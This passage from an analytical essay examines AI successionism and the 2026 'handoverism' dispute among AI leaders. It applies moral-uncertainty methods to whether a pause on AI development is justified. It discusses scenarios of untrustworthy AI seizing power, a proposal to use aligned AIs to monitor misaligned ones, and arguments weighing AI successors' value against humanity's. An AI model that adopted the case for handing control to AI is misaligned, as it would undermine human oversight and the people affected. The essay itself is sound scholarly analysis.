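Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, thinks that writers such as Samuel and the statistician Olle Häggström, who has written about people who welcome humanity's end, target too narrow a group. Torres argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that many technologists oppose being replaced by independent AIs but want enhanced or digital versions of themselves to take over from biological humans. Torres cites Sam Altman's view that people must merge with machines to survive, and a passage in which Amodei says that human minds running as software might one day help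 humanity overcome its physical limits.

Torres distinguishes people who want posthumans to live alongside ordinary humans from people who want posthumans to replace us. Torres then argues that coexistence would not last, because posthumans would see ordinary humans as useless consumers of resources. This might be a good prediction, but it is not evidence that Altman or Amodei wants humanity to disappear, since either man could hope for coexistence and be wrong about whether it is possible.

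The objection does expose a limit of the test. Someone might set *s* at 0 for independent AIs and still be happy for biological humans to die out, as long as uploaded humans remained. The "human-directed future" used as the standard of comparison would then contain no human bodies. A reader who cares about this can also check whether an argument for delay or speed still works if uploaded humans count for nothing. Bostrom's comparison of delay and extinction does, because it gives the same answer for biological populations.

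### The dispute over "handoverism"

In autumn 2026 a wider argument began about people who expect humans to give up control but do not want them to die. In October Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience that his industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him explaining that people accept this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on 18 November and said the views were his own.

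Ruxandra Teslo had by then described the same mood in San Francisco. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), a man who builds AI at a large company tells her that he would not choose permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but that he sees no alternative and fears extinction more. Teslo distinguishes such "handoverists" from the few people who welcome humanity's end, among whom she mentions the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who thinks man evolved to "mine the silicon". Teslo also writes that Elon Musk, who once argued with Google's co-founder Larry Page over letting digital minds take over, now seems to accept the idea.

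Teslo objects to handover by asking how anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent, and what democracy would mean once people no longer decided where their civilization was going. Neither question concerns the value of the AIs. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) reports her estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover. The estimate is her impression of a social scene she had only just joined, so it could easily be far off.

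The dispute reached a larger public on 25 November, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited Amodei's remark that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI, and an old company slide that mentioned a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept handing society over to AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine it.

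Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he rejects letting AI govern society but sees large benefits in letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said that developers may need to slow or stop some uses, including AI that builds its own successors without enough supervision. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

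Amodei's distinction is sound. A passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination and can go back to driving, whereas a handover gives AIs lasting control. But many small delegations could together become irreversible. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that in five, ten or twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. A society in that position might keep the legal right to overrule its machines but be unable to use it.

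Others doubted Amodei's sincerity or consistency. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and thinks other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) argues that building machines to replace people is incompatible with democracy, whatever Amodei says, because nobody voted for the project.

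The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz believed Amodei's denial, which he found consistent with Amodei's public record. In *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published on 4 December, he makes a different criticism, which applies to the whole industry. He writes that most AI companies know handover is deeply unwanted but have nothing better to offer ("The Plan is No Plan"). In his view, every alternative to handover he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence.

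Mowshowitz discusses one serious attempt at an alternative, by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, in which humans would use well-behaved AIs to monitor the rest and keep misaligned systems too weak to endanger the world. Barak's proposal needs a limit on the rate of progress, and according to Mowshowitz he does not know a good way to set or enforce one. This supports the claim that nobody has a finished plan, but it doesn't prove that no plan is possible. A company could also drift into a handover because it lacks a plan, without judging AI successors to be valuable.

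### What handover and extinction imply for pace

A person can support a handover and still regard human extinction as the worst possible outcome. They may want a trustworthy AI in charge to keep people alive, and they can set *s* at 0 for the kind of AI that would seize power and kill everyone. As Teslo reads him, Alexander would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, but only after people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, which could take a long time. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander also still supports advocacy for a global pause.

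Suppose Eva values a future under humans at 1, a future under a trustworthy superintelligence at 1.2, and a future under an untrustworthy one at 0. Based on present tests, she is 60 percent confident that the best available system is trustworthy. Handing over to it is therefore worth 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 on average, so she would rather leave humans in charge. She should hand over only when her confidence exceeds about 83 percent. If ten more years of research would raise it to 90 percent, she should want those ten years, even though she would like AI to rule in the end.

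Eva's answer changes if humans are likely to lose control while they wait. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an untrustworthy AI will seize power unless a handover comes first. Keeping humans in charge is then worth only 0.5, and Eva should hand over if she is more than about 42 percent confident. The man Teslo met reasons similarly. He might be wrong about the odds, but he accepts an early handover because he despairs of keeping control, and he need not have a high opinion of AIs in general. An effective pause would remove much of his reason for haste.

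People who would accept extinction also differ about pace, depending on which successors they would accept:

| View | Would extinction be acceptable? | What it implies for pace |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over to an AI that has earned trust | No | Wait until tests can justify the trust, if humans can keep control |
| Hand over because humans will lose control anyway | No | Hurry only if a pause would not hold |
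| Let good successors replace humanity | Yes, if they are good enough | Wait if time would improve them |
| Let any intelligent successors replace humanity | Yes | The far future gives almost no reason to wait or to hurry |
| Prefer almost any AI to humans | Yes | Oppose a pause that mainly prevents takeovers |

Faggella, who favours slower progress, belongs in the third row. The value of successors is a strong reason against a pause only in the last row, and even there a pause could be worthwhile if it improved the successors enough.

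## How to decide when the value of successors is uncertain

Many people who think about AI successors cannot settle on a single value of *s*. Suppose Ben has become unsure. He now expects an AI civilization to be conscious and to contain both more happiness and more suffering than a human one, and he divides his belief among three moral views:

- He gives 40 percent to a utilitarian view that adds happiness and subtracts suffering, on which the AI future would be exactly as good as a human-directed one (*s* = 1).
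- He gives 40 percent to a humanity-first view, on which nothing AIs did could make up for the loss of humanity's own future (*s* = 0).
- He gives 20 percent to a suffering-focused view, on which the AI future would be worse than an empty universe (*s* = −0.5).

He still has to decide whether to support Ana's ten-year pause, which would lower the risk of takeover from 10 percent to 5.

### Doubts about facts and doubts about morality

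Ben used to give successors a 50 percent chance of being conscious. That was uncertainty about a fact, which a better theory of consciousness might have resolved. His uncertainty now is moral. Proof that the AIs were conscious would not settle which of his three views is right, because the views differ on how much an AI civilization is worth even given the same facts about it.

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that people should handle doubt about facts and doubt about morality in the same way. They imagine Sophie, who is certain that she ought not to eat a person but unsure whether a chicken counts as one. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person in the moral sense. They argue that it would be bizarre if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken. Someone unsure whether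 a machine with desires but no feelings would matter morally could easily be in Sophie's position.

One objection is that it makes no sense to speak of the chance that a moral theory is true, because moral truths, if there are any, could not have been otherwise. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the same is true of the thousandth digit of π, yet someone who has not worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the digit is 7. Philosophers still dispute whether morality is like mathematics in this way. Those who deny it would tell Ben simply to do what the true moral view requires, but that is little help to someone who doesn't know which view is true.

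### Expected choiceworthiness

An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a particular moral view. To find its expected choiceworthiness, Ben multiplies its choiceworthiness under each view by his credence in that view (his degree of belief in it) and adds up the results. MacAskill and colleagues recommend choosing the option with the highest total whenever the views' assessments can be compared.

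For Ana's pause, the gain on each view is the five-point cut in risk multiplied by 1 − *s*:

| View | Credence | *s* | Gain from the pause | Gain × credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 40 percent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Humanity-first | 40 percent | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Suffering-focused | 20 percent | −0.5 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| Average or total | | 0.3 | | 0.035 |

Ben gets the same answer if he averages *s* first. The average is 0.3, so the pause keeps 70 percent of the benefit it would have at *s* = 0. In a billion-year future, that is worth 35 million years of delay. The highest acceptable chance that the pause becomes permanent falls from 5.3 percent to about 3.6 percent.

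Ben gives the utilitarian view as much credence as any other, but it barely affects the result. On that view, the pause gains nothing and loses only a hundred-millionth of the future, so the total mostly reflects the views on which more is at stake.

### Comparing what is at stake on different views

Ben's table gives a human-directed future a value of 1 on every view. Readers can easily miss this assumption, which is hard to justify because moral theories don't share a unit of value.

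MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with someone who thinks human welfare matters 10,000 times as much as animal welfare, but gives some credence to the view that they matter equally. The equal view could mean that animals matter far more than this person thought, or that humans matter far less. In their example, a man is choosing between chicken and a vegetarian meal. A credence of about 1 percent in the equal view is enough to rule out the chicken if that view means animals matter more, but he would need about 99 percent if it means humans matter less.

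With AI successors, the choice of scale can even reverse the decision. Suppose someone divides their credence equally between a view on which the AI future is half as good as the human one and a view on which it is twice as good:

| | Human future set at 1 | AI future set at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI future is half as good | Human 1, AI 0.5 | Human 2, AI 1 |
| AI future is twice as good | Human 1, AI 2 | Human 0.5, AI 1 |
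| Average | Human 1, AI 1.25 | Human 1.25, AI 1 |

Preventing a takeover does harm on average on the left and good on the right, although the credences and ratios are the same. MacAskill and colleagues regard both kinds of scale as legitimate. They treat each as a different moral theory and think people should use ordinary moral argument to divide their credence between them. Here, an even division would make the two futures equal, and any other division would favour one of them.

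A utilitarian who is unsure only how happy AIs would be can use human happiness as a fixed unit, since everyone has some experience of it, but someone who is unsure how much happiness matters compared with humanity's survival has no such unit.

When theories cannot be compared at all, MacAskill and colleagues would rescale them so that each has the same variance, a measure of how widely its assessments of the options are spread. This gives theories equal influence before they are weighted by credence. But if Ben considers only pausing and not pausing, rescaling also makes the utilitarian view's tiny objection to pausing as large as the other views' reasons in favour. Measuring the spread over many more options would keep the objection small, but he would then have to decide which options to include.

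### Views with enormous stakes

Suppose Ben also gives 1 percent credence to a view on which the AI future would be a thousand times as bad as a human-directed future is good. His average *s* drops from 0.3 to about −9.7, and Ana's pause becomes worth more than half of the entire human future. If he instead gives that 1 percent to a view on which the AI future would be a thousand times as good, his average rises to about 10.3 and he should strongly oppose the pause. With 1 percent credence in each, the two cancel out, and his decision would then depend on which view he finds very slightly more credible.

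Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. It is hard to dismiss here because *s* could be enormous. If only AI successors created digital minds, *s* might be 10¹⁵, and even a one-in-a-trillion chance of that would add 1,000 to the average.

The problem is worse when a theory holds that an act is infinitely wrong, because any credence in that theory outweighs all finite considerations. But people should also give some credence to an opposing theory on which refusing to act is infinitely wrong, and then every option's expected value is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues reply that uncertainty about facts causes the same problem, since nobody should be certain that there is no infinitely good heaven. They conclude that fanaticism is not an objection to their method in particular. This is fair, but they also admit that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution, so Ben still doesn't know what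 to do about his 1 percent.

### Acting on the most credible view

Ben could avoid all comparisons of scale by following whichever theory he finds most credible, but he gives the utilitarian and humanity-first views 40 percent each. He might break the tie by splitting the humanity-first view into two versions, one that values human culture and one that values the human species. If he gives each version 20 percent, the utilitarian view becomes the most credible and he opposes the pause, although he has learned nothing about AI or ethics.

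*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a more extreme case. Suppose someone acts on whichever single theory they find most likely, and has 10 percent credence in egoism and 90 percent in utilitarianism, split evenly among ten versions. They would have to act as an egoist, because each version of utilitarianism gets only 9 percent.

A better rule is to choose the option that is most likely to be right. Ben has a combined credence of 60 percent in the humanity-first and suffering-focused views, which both favour the pause, so he would support it. But this rule ignores how much is at stake. If Ben instead had 60 percent credence in the utilitarian view and 40 percent in the humanity-first view, he would have to reject the pause. He would do so to save a hundred-millionth of the future, despite a 40 percent chance that the pause was worth 5 percent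 of it.

Both rules also exclude some sensible compromises. MacAskill and colleagues describe a choice between three options. Two are each ideal on one theory and extremely wrong on the other, while the third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems clearly best for someone who finds the theories equally plausible, even though they can be certain it is wrong. A four-year pause might be a similar compromise, because Ben could be right to choose it even if it is too long on one of his views and too short on the others.

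### A moral parliament

Newberry and Ord develop an idea of Bostrom's in which a person imagines a parliament of moral theories. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate before they vote. They bargain as if a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. (The delegates are imaginary, so the person can suppose that they never find out.)

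In the paper's example, Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The theory she finds most credible favours the pie, and the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible. According to the paper, her parliament would probably choose the curry, because few delegates love it but none strongly objects to it.

Ben's parliament would have 40 utilitarians, 40 humanity-first delegates and 20 delegates focused on suffering. The utilitarians would have almost no objection to a ten-year pause based on its effect on the distant future, but they would strongly oppose a permanent one. They could offer their votes in return for a firm end date. The suffering-focused delegates might ask for research on how to prevent suffering in digital minds, which the utilitarians would also want. A plausible result is a pause with an end date and a research programme on AI welfare.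 This is only a guess, since the method does not specify exactly how the delegates would bargain.

No theory can gain extra delegates by claiming that the stakes are enormous, so the parliament largely avoids fanaticism. However, its choices can go round in a circle. Suppose three equally credible views rank a halt, a slowdown and full speed as follows:

- One prefers a halt, then a slowdown, then full speed.
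- Another prefers a slowdown, then full speed, then a halt.
- The last prefers full speed, then a halt, then a slowdown, because it thinks a slowdown would cost lives without giving researchers enough time.

Two thirds of the delegates prefer a halt to a slowdown, two thirds prefer a slowdown to full speed, and two thirds prefer full speed to a halt. If the parliament votes on two options at a time, the order of the votes determines the result. Newberry and Ord accept that this is a major defect. It would disappear if the parliament considered every decision in a person's life at once, but nobody could work out what such a parliament would choose.

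### Bargaining between views

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the voting and make the bargaining precise. They use a standard solution from game theory named after John Nash. Each view's gain is how much better it rates an option than the disagreement point, which is what would happen if no bargain were reached. With two views, the solution is the option that maximizes

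(gain on view 1)^(credence in view 1) × (gain on view 2)^(credence in view 2).

An option that leaves either view with no gain scores zero, which encourages compromise. The formula also doesn't require the two views to share a common scale, because doubling all the values on one view multiplies every option's score by the same factor.

Suppose Farah has 60 percent credence in the humanity-first view and 40 percent in a view that only the most capable minds matter, so that galaxies settled by humans are almost wasted. If both views value galaxies equally and each additional galaxy counts as much as the last, maximizing expected choiceworthiness gives humans every galaxy. The Nash bargaining solution gives humans 60 percent of the galaxies and AI successors 40 percent, as long as the disagreement point leaves both views with nothing.

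A better bargain might let humans keep Earth while successors settle elsewhere. Suppose a secure and lasting human Earth would achieve 70 percent of what matters on the humanity-first view. On the other view, leaving humans one planet among 20 billion galaxies would lose almost nothing. The Nash solution then selects this division for any credence in the humanity-first view up to 70 percent. Expected choiceworthiness, with both views on the same scale, selects it up to about 77 percent, so the choice between the methods matters little when a compromise is this good.

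But this is a bargain between Farah's moral views, and AIs that had seized power would have no reason to respect it. Humans could keep Earth by agreement only if they first had enough control to set the terms. Both views therefore give Farah some reason to support a pause that helps humans keep that control, as long as the pause is temporary, because a permanent one would leave the successors with nothing.

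The result also depends heavily on the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several options, including the worst outcome for each view and doing nothing, but find no clear way to choose among them. For Farah, doing nothing might mean that the AI race continues. If she expects the race to achieve 10 percent of the possible value on the humanity-first view and 50 percent on the other, the human share of the galaxies in the bargain falls from 60 percent to 34 percent. The share falls because the humanity-first view does worse than the other if there is no bargain.

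The Nash solution also fails to distinguish between sharing and gambling. If each galaxy counts equally, giving humans 60 percent of the galaxies scores the same as a lottery that gives them a 60 percent chance of getting them all. Most people who want to share would not accept the lottery as a substitute.

The result of bargaining also depends on how decisions are grouped. If Ben's views bargained over Ana's pause alone, with each view's worse option as the disagreement point, the Nash solution would be a lottery with a 60 percent chance of pausing, however little the utilitarian view had to lose. If they bargained over several policies together, the utilitarian view could give way on the pause in return for its preferred option on a policy where it had more at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think a good method should depend less on this grouping. They tentatively prefer at least one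 version of expected choiceworthiness, though they acknowledge that bargaining resists fanaticism somewhat better.

Other philosophers are more favourable to bargaining. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) imagines dividing a person's resources among representatives of different theories, in proportion to the person's credence in each theory, and then letting the representatives trade. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in a similar way, by splitting their donations among causes that different theories recommend.

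A government could divide a research budget like this more easily than a pause. If safety research takes ten years to produce a reliable method of control, a six-year pause might have most of the drawbacks of a ten-year pause and none of the benefits.

### Does ignorance favour neither side?

Barnett suspends judgement about whether AI successors would be better or worse than humans, and concludes that delay is no better a default than acceleration. He argues that if AIs would have better values, waiting risks entrenching inferior human ones. He finds the case for acceleration much clearer from the perspective of people alive now, so he bases his decision on that perspective.

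He is right that someone who knows nothing about successors cannot simply assume they would be worthless. But withholding judgement about *s* is different from believing that it averages 1, which is what would make the far future irrelevant to a pause that only prevents takeovers. People can express ignorance by treating every value in a range as equally likely, and the average then depends on the range they choose:

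| Range of *s* | Average *s* | Gain from Ana's pause |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 to 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 to 4 | 2 | −0.05 |

Uncertainty about the value of successors doesn't by itself justify using the rows with an average of 1. That average requires believing that the chance of successors doing better than humans, weighted by how much better, exactly balances the chance of their doing worse, weighted by how much worse. If the average is even slightly below 1, the expected loss is larger than what the far future loses from Ana's ten-year delay. If Ben keeps his 40 percent credence in *s* = 0 and his 20 percent credence in *s* = −0.5, the remaining 40 percent would have to average 2.75 to bring his overall average to 1. Someone might defend such a high figure by arguing that AIs would be far more numerous than humans or much better at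 creating happiness, but those are claims about what successors are like, and they need evidence just as much as the claim that successors are worthless.

Moral uncertainty may lower the average below 1. MacAskill and colleagues argue that even people who favour impartiality should give their families some extra weight, because they should have some credence that family matters more and almost none that strangers matter more. Human descendants might deserve a little extra weight for the same reason. If Ben gave 80 percent credence to impartiality (*s* = 1) and 20 percent to a view on which human flourishing counts double (*s* = 0.5), his average would be 0.9. The parallel isn't perfect, because some people think that more capable minds matter more than humans do, and giving that view some credence would raise the average.

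Barnett's moral reasoning raises a similar difficulty. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he says he finds the one perspective that clearly favours delay uncompelling, but he could still give it some credence. If he gave 10 percent to a view with an *s* of 0 and 90 percent to views with an *s* of 1, Ana's pause would be worth 5 million years of delay. He could reasonably resist this conclusion by rejecting the common scale or limiting how much the far future counts, but neither reply follows from ignorance about AIs.

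He has a better point about fragile estimates. If *s* has a 51 percent chance of being 0 and a 49 percent chance of being 2, preventing takeovers is good on average, but if the chances are reversed, it is bad on average. A government that followed such estimates closely would keep changing its policy. In both cases, however, finding out the true value of *s* before choosing a successor would gain 0.49 times the value of a human-directed future.

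### Learning before an irreversible choice

Suppose *s* is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Handing the future to AIs without knowing which is worth 1 on average, the same as keeping humans in charge. If people could find out first, they would hand over when *s* was 2 and keep control when it was 0. The average would then be

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

Learning is worth the difference, 0.5, because it allows people to avoid the bad successors without giving up the good ones.

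This advantage depends on being able to wait. Humans who keep control can usually decide to hand it over later, whereas AIs with lasting control might never give it back. Symmetrical ignorance about *s* can therefore be a reason to wait, even though it is no reason to prefer either humans or AIs as the eventual rulers.

MacAskill and colleagues apply the same reasoning to moral questions in general. They imagine a foundation choosing between spending $10 million on malaria nets and $10 million on campaigns against caged hens. The foundation's leader thinks there is a 1 percent chance that one cage-free year for a hen is worth a hundredth of a year of healthy human life. By their figures, she should pay up to $3.7 million to learn the truth before making the grant. If philosophical argument reaches the right answer 90 percent of the time, it is worth up to $2.3 million to her. If it is 70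 percent reliable, it is worth nothing, because she would fund malaria nets whatever the result.

Tests of AI successors would also be imperfect. The table gives the value of a test that is equally reliable for good and bad successors, as a share of a human-directed future:

| Reliability of the test | *s* equally likely to be 0 or 2 | *s* 80 percent likely to be 0, otherwise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.5 | 0.2 |
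| 90 percent | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 80 percent | 0.3 | 0 |
| 70 percent | 0.2 | 0 |
| 50 percent | 0 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, people start out so doubtful that an 80 percent reliable test could not convince them to hand over. Learning is also worthless for this choice if *s* cannot be above 1. On Ben's three original views AIs never do better than humans, so he would keep humans in charge whatever he learned. (The answer could still help him decide how much to sacrifice to prevent a takeover.)

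Whether this supports a pause depends on how much more people would learn during one. Some research on AI minds would happen without a pause, and researchers might learn more from advanced systems than from the weaker ones available during a pause. If *s* is equally likely to be 0 or 2, a pause that added a 10 percent chance of finding out which would gain 0.05 from learning, as much as Ana's pause gains at *s* = 0.

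Ten years may be enough to improve tests for consciousness but not to settle whether a happy AI civilization could make up for the loss of humanity. Philosophers have argued about related questions for centuries. MacAskill and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because so few people have worked on them. They estimate that the world probably spends less than 0.05 percent of its income on directly asking what we ought to do. A pause would not automatically raise that share, and governments would have to pay for the research.

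People would also have to act on what they learned. If they discovered that *s* was 2 but refused to step aside, the discovery would be worthless for this purpose. If there were a 30 percent chance that they would step aside, perfect knowledge would be worth 0.15 instead of 0.5. This seems a serious limitation, since few people would vote to be replaced even if a report found that their successors would be twice as valuable.

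Waiting can also close off options, because a pause that became permanent would prevent any handover, however good the successors turned out to be. A pause whose only benefit was a 10 percent chance of revealing *s* would be worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent and forfeiting the future's value were below about 4.8 percent. A takeover during the pause could also make learning *s* useless.

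Deaths during the pause cannot be reversed when the research is finished. On Barnett's assumptions, a ten-year pause causes the deaths of 8.3 percent of the present population. Suppose Ben values the whole human-directed future as much as everyone now alive. The pause would then need to add at least a 17 percent chance of revealing *s* for learning alone to justify those deaths. A lower chance would be enough if the pause also prevented a takeover that would have killed people.

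### The possibility of suffering on a vast scale

MacAskill and colleagues argue that uncertainty is also a reason to give suffering extra weight. Some plausible moral views hold that relieving suffering matters more than creating happiness, others hold that the two matter equally, and no reasonable view holds that relieving suffering matters less. Someone who gives some credence to both kinds of plausible view should therefore care somewhat more about suffering than a classical utilitarian does.

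Even a modest credence that suffering counts for more than happiness can make a large difference if the AI future contains a lot of both. Suppose the AI future would have 4 units of happiness and 3 of suffering, while the human-directed future would have 1.2 and 0.2. If happiness and suffering count equally, both futures are worth 1. If suffering counts double, the AI future is worth −2 and the human-directed one 0.8. With 10 percent credence that suffering counts double, the AI future is worth 0.7 on average and the human-directed one 0.98, so *s*, the ratio of the two, falls from 1 to about 0.71. This drop is a reason not to let AIs take over before anyone knows how they would treat one another.

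The figures could just as easily be reversed, if humans mistreated digital minds and AI successors did not. Then *s* would rise to 1.4, and a pause that kept humans in charge without changing how they treated digital minds could make the future worse. A permanent pause might prevent digital suffering under both humans and AI successors, but factory farming and wild animal suffering could continue for as long as Earth stayed habitable.

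If suffering counts for enough, both futures could be worse than nothing, and *s* becomes misleading. With a human-directed future worth −1 and an AI future worth −3, *s* is 3, although the AI future is worse. Ben should then compare the two values directly. Preventing a takeover would still be an improvement, and delay, ordinarily a loss, would become a benefit because each year without settlement would avoid the suffering it brought. But he would also have a reason to oppose a pause that made human settlement of space more likely than no settlement.

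## Whether public policy should count AI successors at all

Ben can act on his own doubts about AI successors, but a government deciding whether to pause AI acts for millions of other people, most of whom have never thought about the question. Its analysts have to decide whether to count an AI civilization's gains at all before they estimate how much that civilization would be worth. Economists call this a question of standing. A being has standing in a cost-benefit analysis if the analysts count its gains and losses.

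### Standing in cost-benefit analysis

In *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, Whittington and MacRae (1986) complained that analysts paid too little attention to whose benefits they were counting. Their difficult cases included foreigners, fetuses, criminals, future generations and nonhuman entities. The case of criminals raises the question of whether a burglar's enjoyment of a stolen television should count as a benefit of having fewer police.

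They listed four ways of giving someone standing. People can take part in the decision, or analysts can count their preferences. For people who cannot express preferences, analysts can count their welfare, or somebody they did not choose can represent them. AI successors that don't exist yet cannot take part and have no preferences. Analysts could estimate their welfare, but only by guessing whether they would be conscious and how they would live. A representative would have to make the same guesses, and the people most eager to represent them might work for AI companies.

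Later economists looked for a principle to settle such cases. Zerbe (1991), in *Comment*, argued that standing is a question of rights, so analysts should look to the law. By that test, AIs seem to lack standing, since none has legal rights that would qualify it. But a legislature debating a pause can change the law, so it can't rely on current law to decide whether AIs ought to have rights.

Dobes writes in *A cross-border perspective on 'standing' in cost-benefit analysis* that analysts usually count the whole of society, or at least a country's legal citizens, apparently because they pay for public projects through their taxes. This reason would exclude AI successors, but applied strictly it would also exclude small children. Future humans have a better claim than AI successors because they will inherit the public debt.

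Trumbull (1990) argues in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?* that cost-benefit analysis is useful only where people generally agree that its underlying value assumptions are legitimate. Such agreement would be very hard to reach for an analysis that treated the replacement of humanity as a possible gain.

### What the American guidance says

In the United States, Circular A-4 guides federal agencies when they assess regulations. Congress could legislate a pause without following it, but it shows how a government already handles similar problems. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the circular in 2003 and replaced it in November 2023. A 2025 executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, instructed OMB to bring back the 2003 version, and OMB did so that February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

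Under the 2003 version, agencies concentrate on citizens and residents of the United States and report effects on other countries separately. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the 2023 version kept that main focus but described various situations in which agencies could look beyond it. In *Advice on Guidance*, an official peer reviewer of the draft argued that the primary analysis should still cover only people within the country. He accepted that counting benefits worldwide might encourage other countries to make agreements, but thought this was uncertain.

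Leaving out foreigners would make little difference to whether a pause saves lives on balance. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so an analysis that counted only Americans would ignore about 96 percent of the people a takeover might kill, but it would also ignore nearly all the people abroad who would die waiting for cures. About 0.9 percent of Americans die each year, close to the figure for the world, so the cut in risk needed to justify each year of delay would hardly change.

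Future generations have standing, but benefits to them count for less the later they come. Agencies discount future benefits at 3 and 7 percent a year, and for effects that span generations they may add a calculation at a lower positive rate. A benefit a century away counts for about a nineteenth of the same benefit today at 3 percent, and for less than an eight-hundredth at 7 percent. A benefit a thousand years away counts for only about one part in 7 trillion, even at 3 percent. An analyst who applied these rates to the settlement of space would find it worth almost nothing, whether the settlers were human or AI.

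Cost-benefit analysis counts animals only through their value to people. An agency that protects a rare bird can include what people would pay just to know that the bird survives, which economists call existence value. Applied to AI successors, this approach would add what some people would pay to have AI descendants and subtract what others would pay to avoid being replaced by them. If one person in ten would pay $200 for such descendants and the other nine would each pay $1,000 to prevent them, successors would count as an average loss of $880 per person.

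That figure would measure people's feelings about AI successors, not the successors' own welfare. It would also depend on who has money. An enthusiast prepared to spend $50 billion would cancel out 50 million opponents prepared to spend $1,000 each.

### Beings who exist only if the policy creates them

Farm animals and foreigners already exist when officials decide whether to count them, but AI successors would have interests only if somebody created them.

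Most policies for future generations concern people who will exist anyway. When engineers design a store for nuclear waste, they assume that people will live nearby in 300 years and try to keep them safe. A policy that affects the risk of human extinction, however, helps determine whether any humans will exist in 300 years. Future humans are then in the same position as AI successors, since both will have interests only if the policy allows them to exist.

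An analyst could therefore exclude both groups on the ground that nobody is harmed by never existing. The same rule would still protect AIs that are coming in any case, so if researchers used a pause to make those AIs' lives less miserable, the improvement would count. (Strictly speaking, a delay might produce different individual AIs, just as it would lead to different children being born, but governments do not stop caring about future safety for that reason.)

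A policy that counts future humans but leaves out AI successors needs another defence. One is that we know humans can be happy but do not know whether AIs can. That justifies giving successors less weight, perhaps much less, but it would justify giving them none only if we were certain that they cannot be happy. This defence also becomes weaker as the science of consciousness improves.

A better defence is that a government belongs to a particular community that continues through time. The preamble to the US Constitution speaks of "ourselves and our Posterity", and most citizens would understand posterity to mean their children's children. A state may favour its own future members without claiming that nobody else matters, as it does when it spends more on its own schools than on schools abroad. However, this partiality allows a government to do less for outsiders, not to torture them, so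 it could more easily justify refusing to create AI successors than mistreating them once they exist.

Public policy that counts future AIs but not future humans seems impossible to defend, because no state owes more to hypothetical AIs than to its citizens' grandchildren.

### What polls reveal about replacement and handover

Trumbull's condition makes public opinion relevant, but pollsters have mostly asked about other things. The closest evidence is about how much authority people would give AI. In a Quinnipiac University survey of 1,397 US adults from 19 to 23 March 2026, only 15 percent said they would be willing to have a job in which an AI program directly supervised them, assigning tasks and setting schedules (ARY News, *AI Manager Role Accepted by 15 Percent of Americans in New Poll*, 2026). People who reject an AI boss seem unlikely to want an AI government, though they couldn't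 quit a permanent handover as they could a job.

In the same month, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,500 US adults which things AI should do instead of people (margin of error 2.2 percentage points). According to CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*, those who would not let AI manage their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose using it to analyse military intelligence. This suggests that many people apply a general attitude to delegation across very different tasks.

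People also doubt AI's moral judgement. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 adult citizens, taken from 29 May to 1 June 2026, three quarters thought AI incapable of making ethical decisions (Weimer 2026, *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*). A majority still agreed that AI would open up new possibilities and relieve suffering. Respondents may want the benefits of AI without wanting it to decide what it produces.

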